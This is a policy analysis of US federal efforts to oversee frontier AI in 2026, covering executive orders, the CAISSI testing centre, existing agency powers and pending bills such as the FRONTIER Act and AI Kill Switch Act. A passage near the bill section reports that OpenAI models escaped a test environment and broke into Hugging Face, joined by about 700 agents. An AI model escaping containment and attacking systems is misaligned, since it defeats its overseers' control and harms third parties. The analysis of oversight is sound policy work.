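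Money is another weakness. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that would work with companies to find and fix software flaws, but it provided no new funds. According to the Congressional Research Service, Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for any in its 2027 budget. Treasury may be able to keep paying for the clearinghouse if it is an office doing Treasury's own work. If it became a separate agency and relied on other agencies' money, the one-year limit would apply from the summer of 2027.

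### A new name, a task force and White House control

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, 2026, directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in new documents. The legal definition stayed the same, and *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts also kept their wording. In the order, Trump asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new definition for Congress. The president could direct how officials wrote, but he needed Congress to change even the technology's name in law.

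The administration announced an agreement with the industry on the same day. Trump posted pages signed by him and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

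A few days later, Trump announced a four-member Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as its leader. The group is also meant to communicate with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The force resembles Nixon's environmental council of 1969, but Trump cannot follow it with a reorganization plan.

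The White House was also taking a closer interest in CAISSI. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official mentioned problems with coordination.

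By November 8 the arrangement appeared to have begun, at least informally. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a recent request for CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The administration's concern about coordination is plausible. The June order alone divided frontier model security among three lead agencies and directed them to consult three other offices, including those of Kratsios and Cairncross. An official close to the president could settle disagreements among them more easily than the head of a small center in Commerce could.

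Critics worry about the center's independence. CAISSI never had much legal independence, because its staff already worked for a secretary whom the president could fire. But it could lose the habit of reaching technical findings without first asking whether they suit the president's policy. Kratsios's job includes promoting American AI, and a month before these reports he had urged the United Nations Security Council not to create new international bodies that might hold the technology back. If CAISSI found a serious danger in a model from a company that had just signed an agreement with the president, its staff would report it to officials with a stake in that agreement.

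None of the reports shows that White House officials changed a test result. But the halt in publication makes that concern more serious, because outsiders can no longer compare the center's findings with what the administration says about a model. The informal arrangement also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. NIST holds the agreements with companies, so a Commerce official would presumably still have to sign or change them, even if the White House gave the instruction.

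### Which parts of a regulator these tools can supply

| Part of a regulator | Can a president supply it without Congress? | Example from federal AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Yes, within existing budgets and the rules on loans | CAISSI officials reporting to the White House |
| Testing | Yes, if companies cooperate | The NSA's tests and the 30-day access period |
| Coordination | Yes | The Super Intelligence Force |
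| Its own long-term budget | No | The clearinghouse began without new money |
| Binding duties for companies | Only where a statute already provides the power | The 2023 order's use of the Defense Production Act |
| Penalties | Only those already in law | The June order's instruction to prioritize computer crime cases |
| Protection from the next president | No | Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 |

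The penalties in the June order apply to people who use AI to break into computers or to commit further crimes while doing so. A developer does not face them just for releasing a dangerous model or refusing to let the government test one.

A president could therefore build an organization much like a regulator, with laboratories, experts and a director who can call the heads of the largest AI companies. It might work nearly as well as a regulator as long as the companies cooperated, and they might, because they want government contracts and would prefer to avoid stricter laws. But voluntary cooperation gives the companies some control over the organization, since each can leave if the tests become too slow or the findings too embarrassing. The EPA's power over pesticide registration in 1970 did not depend on companies' goodwill.

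The administration has sometimes gone beyond voluntary cooperation. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither the June order nor any change to CAISI gave officials the power to do this. If a company challenged such a requirement in court, the government would have to cite an existing law.

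## Whether existing federal powers over frontier AI would add up to a regulator

Several federal agencies already administer laws that reach AI companies, and a president with renewed reorganization authority could propose moving those powers into one body. The argument for doing so, by analogy with the EPA, has four premises:

1. Federal agencies already hold powers relevant to the safety of frontier AI.
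2. Those powers are scattered among agencies with other jobs.
3. A reorganization plan could separate them from the agencies that hold them now.
4. Together, they would let one agency set safety standards for frontier models and enforce them.

Relevant powers exist and are scattered, but a reorganization plan could cleanly separate only some of them from their current agencies. The argument fails mainly because the combined powers would not amount to safety regulation. Nearly all of them concern something else, such as exports, misleading advertising or the security of government computers.

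### What each agency can do now

The Ash Council's 1970 list of pollution programs gave the agency that ran each one, its spending and its staff. Most of the agencies below mainly do other work, so their spending and staff would mean little here. This table instead shows the powers a safety regulator would need.

| Power | Home | Require a test before release? | Inspect? | Order a correction? | Fine? |
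|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Commerce (CAISSI) | No | Only with consent | No | No |
| Export controls | Commerce (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Only as a condition of an export license | Yes, to enforce export rules | Can refuse or revoke an export license | Yes, for export violations |
| Defense Production Act information powers | The president, who can delegate them | No | Yes | No | Only for refusing to comply |
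| Cybersecurity | Homeland Security (CISA) | No | No | Only to civilian federal agencies | No |
| National laboratories and nuclear secrets | Energy | No | Only with consent | Through a court, to protect nuclear weapons secrets | Only for crimes involving those secrets |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission | Only as part of an order or settlement | Can demand documents and testimony | Yes, after a settlement or a finding of a violation | Mostly for breaking an earlier order or rule |

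CAISSI is the only entry whose main job is to examine advanced AI models. Congress provided up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The pollution programs on the Ash Council's list spent about 40 times as much in 1970, without adjusting for inflation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has the strongest power in the table because it can refuse permission in advance. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it require a license before a company sends a controlled item abroad, and allows civil fines of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In January 2025 the bureau issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can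 run the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The bureau could write another, but it would still be controlling exports, and a model can do as much harm in the United States as abroad.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records and premises. The Biden administration justified its reporting requirement for AI developers on the grounds that the law covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Someone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The power expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and the government generally cannot publish what it learns if a company asks for confidential treatment.

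CISA mostly advises private companies, but a 2022 law required it to write rules under which operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, must report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Those reports could reveal that someone had used an AI model in an attack, though they would come after the attack and mostly from its victims.

The Energy Department has scientists who can judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. It also has an unusual legal power under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out, and lets the government ask a court to stop its release. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others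 published similar material. The government might use the same law against an AI model that could reveal bomb designs, although no one knows how a court would treat a model that could produce a secret but had not yet done so. The law does not cover help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. These definitions are broad enough to cover some safety failures. After hackers took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers of the hotel company Wyndham, the FTC sued the company over its poor security. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that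 the unfairness power could apply.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can therefore compel a company to hand over safety information that CAISSI can only request. But in these cases the FTC must determine whether the company treated consumers unfairly or misled them, and a company can be honest with its customers about a model that endangers other people.

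### Separating the powers from their present homes

The 1970 plan used the boundary of a nuclear plant to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's radiation standards from the rest of its work. Federal powers over frontier AI have fewer natural boundaries of this kind.

The FTC's power is the hardest to divide, because a few sentences of law cover nearly every business. A plan could transfer the power "insofar as" it concerned frontier AI models. But one model may answer medical questions, run a shopping assistant and write code. If a company advertised the shopping assistant dishonestly, the FTC and the new agency could both claim the case, or each could leave it to the other.

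Export controls would be easier to divide. The new agency could license exports of model weights, while the Bureau of Industry and Security kept everything else, including computer chips. The split would still be awkward, because both sets of controls aim to keep foreign rivals from getting advanced AI, and an exporter might need a license from each agency for the same project.

Moving the Energy Department's experts could make them less useful. They can test what a model knows about nuclear weapons because they work on those weapons, with access to secret information and other specialists. The same problem applies to CISA, whose knowledge of attacks comes from its work with government networks and infrastructure companies.

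The Ash Council's staff left a program in place if the EPA could get the same help from it through an agreement. By that test, the Energy Department's laboratories and CISA should stay where they are. The new agency would receive CAISI, some export controls and perhaps part of the FTC's work.

The president can already delegate the Defense Production Act's information powers to the Commerce secretary, who could put one official in charge of those powers, CAISI and the export bureau. A reorganization plan would mainly add some of the FTC's power, or move the Commerce offices away from a secretary who also promotes American industry.

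### A developer about to release a model that failed a safety test

Suppose that a plan put all six powers in one agency despite these difficulties. A company intends to release a new model to American customers next week. Government testers, working under a voluntary agreement, find that it can help a person with little training break into hospital computers. The company disputes the test and wants to go ahead.

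The agency would be better informed than any federal office is now. It could use the Defense Production Act to demand the company's test results and send inspectors, as long as it could connect the demand to national defense. CAISI's testers could then check what the company handed over. But the Act covers existing information and does not clearly let officials make the company run a new experiment, so the agency would still need the company's cooperation for further tests.

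Export rules might stop the company from sending the weights to a foreign partner, if the agency had already written a rule covering them. They would not stop an American company from offering the model to Americans through its website. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would be more dangerous, because the company could never recall them. But export rules generally do not cover software that is freely available.

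The FTC's power would be the best remaining option, but its usefulness would depend on what the company had promised. If the company had published a policy against releasing a model with this ability, the FTC could accuse it of deception. The agency could act before the release, because the FTC Act lets it ask a court for an injunction when a company is about to break the law. A company that had admitted the failed test, or had never made such a promise, would have a good defense.

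The agency could still argue that the release was unfair. It would have to persuade a judge within days that the model was likely to injure consumers substantially, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the model's benefits did not outweigh the harm. An injunction would be possible but far from certain, partly because the hospital patients would not be the company's customers and a criminal would have to misuse the model before anyone was harmed.

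The agency also couldn't easily fine the company for the release itself. The FTC generally fines companies for breaching an earlier order or rule, and the other fines in the table concern exports, refusals to provide information and nuclear secrets. If the company went ahead with the release, the agency's quickest response might be to warn the public.

A more ambitious agency might try to write a general safety standard before any such case arose. The FTC can issue rules that define particular unfair practices, but the procedure is slow, and the agency must have reason to believe that the practices are widespread. Companies would also cite *West Virginia v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A rule that required government approval of AI models on the basis of a general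 ban on unfair practices would clearly be open to this challenge.

Merging the powers would still have some value. The FTC can compel evidence but has few specialists in dangerous AI abilities. Those specialists work at CAISI, which cannot compel anything. An agency with both could be good at checking whether companies tell the truth about safety. The FTC could get much of the same benefit without a merger by paying CAISI to test models for its cases.

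### The reply that the EPA was weak too

Defenders of the EPA analogy can call this test unfair, because in December 1970 the EPA could not have stopped most factories from releasing a new pollutant the following week either. Congress passed the Clean Air Amendments less than a month after the agency opened and gave it most of its other main powers over the next six years. On this view, a president should build the AI agency first and expect Congress to strengthen it.

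This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an agency must begin with complete powers. A weak agency can gather evidence, attract specialists and help Congress write better laws, as the EPA did with its survey of New Orleans drinking water. But the EPA began with advantages that a merged AI agency would lack:

- **Laws about the problem.** The main programs that moved to the EPA rested on statutes about pollution or pesticides. Officials often found these laws slow and weak, but did not have to argue that Congress had meant them to deal with pollution. An AI agency would have to make that kind of argument in most cases.
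- **People who already did the work.** The EPA opened with about 5,800 employees, and most had worked on pollution before. No comparable federal workforce exists for frontier AI.
- **Money to offer.** Most of the EPA's first budget was for water, largely to help cities build sewage plants. Cities and states therefore had a reason to cooperate with officials who could not order them to do much. The largest AI companies do not need federal grants, though some want government contracts.
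- **A bill that was nearly finished.** The House passed its version of the Clean Air Amendments in June 1970, a month before Nixon sent the EPA plan, and the Senate passed its version in September. The EPA's opening did not start that process.

The most serious problem for the reply is that Congress has not finished AI legislation. The EPA got new powers quickly in 1970 because Congress had already been working on them for months. If Congress is equally close to passing an AI law, that law can name its own agency, and a reorganization plan adds little. Otherwise, the merged agency might spend years with powers that were never meant for its job. The agency could even reduce the pressure for a law, since members of Congress could tell voters that the government already had an AI regulator.

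### The case for leaving the work with existing agencies

Many AI harms depend on how someone uses a model, and other agencies already regulate many of those uses. The Food and Drug Administration can keep some medical software off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of cars with defective driving software. Both powers are stronger than almost anything in the table, and the officials who hold them know more about hospitals or cars than an AI agency would.

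Keeping several agencies involved also makes it harder for one official to suppress an unwelcome finding. If the White House pressed CAISI to ignore a dangerous model, the FTC could still investigate the company. This protection is weaker now that presidents can fire FTC commissioners at will, but a president would still have to interfere with both agencies.

A merger would also take time. The agencies that President Carter reorganized struggled during their first year, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

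These are strong reasons to leave medical software with medical regulators and nuclear secrets with the Energy Department, but they are less convincing for a general-purpose model that can plan cyberattacks. No agency that regulates a particular use would examine such a model before release, and thousands of businesses may build products on it within weeks. The Ash Council argued for controlling each pollutant at the best point along its path, and for some AI risks that point is the company that trains the model.

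The existing agencies could keep most of their work if Congress gave one of them the missing authority to set minimum safety requirements for frontier developers and to halt a dangerous release. Several bills would try to do this.

### How the incidents of 2026 became an argument for legislation

In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unusually strong cyberattack abilities. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the AI policy debate afterwards, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had previously dismissed the national security risks. In early June, before the year's best-known accident, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated the first of these proposals, a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers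 propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) lists the draft's four subjects as frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack. Members of Congress introduced two bills on July 23, within days of the disclosure:

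- The FRONTIER Act came from the June draft, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), so the incident cannot explain most of its contents.
- The AI Kill Switch Act has a closer connection to the incident. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models.

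The incident also led to demands for changes to the FRONTIER Act. By late August, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add language on containing AI models and hoped for a committee vote in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, then pressed for a vote on their own bill. In their letter, the senators cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that companies' own evaluations were not enough.

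On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits of AI models (ARI 2026). Like the public pressure of 1970, their letter did not specify which agency should do the work.

Despite the pressure, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day, and said Congress should not smother American innovation. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Nixon had also been reluctant to act on pollution, but he saw that waiting could hurt him politically.

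### Where the bills would put the power

| Bill | Who would hold the power | Main power | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill to put CAISSI into law (H.R. 9363) | Commerce, inside NIST | Establish the center and authorize its budget | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce | Set minimum requirements, suspend dangerous models | Trahan released an updated summary in November 2026 |
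| SAFE AI Act | The November release does not say | Require safety frameworks and incident reports, use emergency authority | Sponsors released a draft text on December 2, 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy | Require developers to join a testing program | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Order emergency action against dangerous systems | Introduced in July 2026 |

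None of the four bills with a named home would create a separate agency like the EPA.

**The CAISSI bill** is the most modest. The text published by the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, which would be the center's fourth name. Roll Call reports that the committee unanimously approved the bill, which authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Obernolte, its sponsor, said that was too little and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody knew exactly how much the center needed.

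Putting the center into law would stop a secretary from abolishing it but would not give it authority over companies. The June draft took the same approach, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* describes the center's guidelines and standards as voluntary.

Even a mandatory test can have limited effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would make the center evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's ability to keep up. Obernolte's concern about the budget therefore matters almost as much as the center's legal status.

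**The FRONTIER Act** would go much further. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and larger developers would have more duties. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version, sets out three levels:

| Developer | Threshold over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None beyond the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
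| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Let a licensed private organization assess its safety work continuously |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks within 180 days, and violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. Federal officials had no power to set such requirements for the contents of state plans under the Air Quality Act of 1967.

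The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. A company that broke an order could be fined $10 million a day. A company that only just qualified as very large would have spent an average of about $9 million a day on AI development, so the fine would be hard to treat as an ordinary business expense.

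This bill would give the government much better options against the company whose model could help someone break into hospital computers. A large company could face daily fines if the release violated its own framework. The Secretary could stop the release if the risk was imminent and catastrophic. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could not use the emergency power against a model that would probably help criminals attack many small hospitals separately if no single attack would reach that level.

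The July text has two other weaknesses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models. The bill also contains almost nothing about the office that would do this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the position of Under Secretary. The Secretary would appoint that official without a Senate vote. The EPA also began with no organic statute, but it received thousands of employees and their budgets on its first day.

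The bill relies heavily on private organizations to check the largest companies. ARI argues that the government should do the checks at first, because an independent private market for them does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar possibility and notes that with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent. Private organizations might more easily hire specialists at high salaries, but they would have a financial reason to keep the companies happy. The bill tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring licenses and proof of independence from the AI industry.

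On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The revision would put the work in an Office of AI Security at Commerce. Congress would have a clearer body to fund and question, but the office would still be part of a department that promotes American business.

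Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah), the sponsors of **the SAFE AI Act**, released an outline of the bill on the same day. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. The sponsors released the draft text two weeks later, according to Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026).

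The two bills differ most clearly in how they treat the states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. This ban is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53. The SAFE AI Act would set a national minimum and let states require more.

Whether to limit state law affects how much regulatory power would remain if the new federal office proved weak. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping limits on state law would make it harmful overall. Companies can fairly reply that different rules in many states are expensive to follow. The argument for limiting the states is strongest once a federal regulator is actually regulating, which the EPA's history suggests could take several years.

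The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would use the Energy Department instead of Commerce. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in a testing program and provide information on request, and could not release a system unless they complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. These requirements are closer to a condition of release than anything in the CAISSI bill. The bill would also make good use of the scientists and secure facilities at the department's laboratories, though the department would have to build expertise outside its usual work. The department uses advanced AI in its own research, so it might face a smaller version of the conflict that the Ash Council saw in departments that both promoted and regulated an activity.

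The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Congress could not easily pass both this bill and the July version of the FRONTIER Act unchanged, because the FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule would prevent two departments from giving a company conflicting orders, but it would also stop other agencies from acting on the same grounds if the Secretary of Commerce refused to.

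### What happens to the bills in January

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors of any bill it has not passed would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. In early September the FRONTIER Act was still with its lead committee, House Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Sponsors were still publishing summaries and drafts in late November and early December, so they are probably preparing for next year as much as for the last weeks of this one.

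Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, privately suggested to Democratic leaders before the election that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, according to Solender. Such a committee could examine all the proposals together and consider which department should hold the main powers. It might also help with the division of AI among several standing committees, a problem that pollution also posed. But select committees usually cannot send bills to the full House unless the House authorizes them to, and the existing committees would have good reason to object. Because of the filibuster, any bill would also usually need support from both parties in the Senate, whoever controlled the House.
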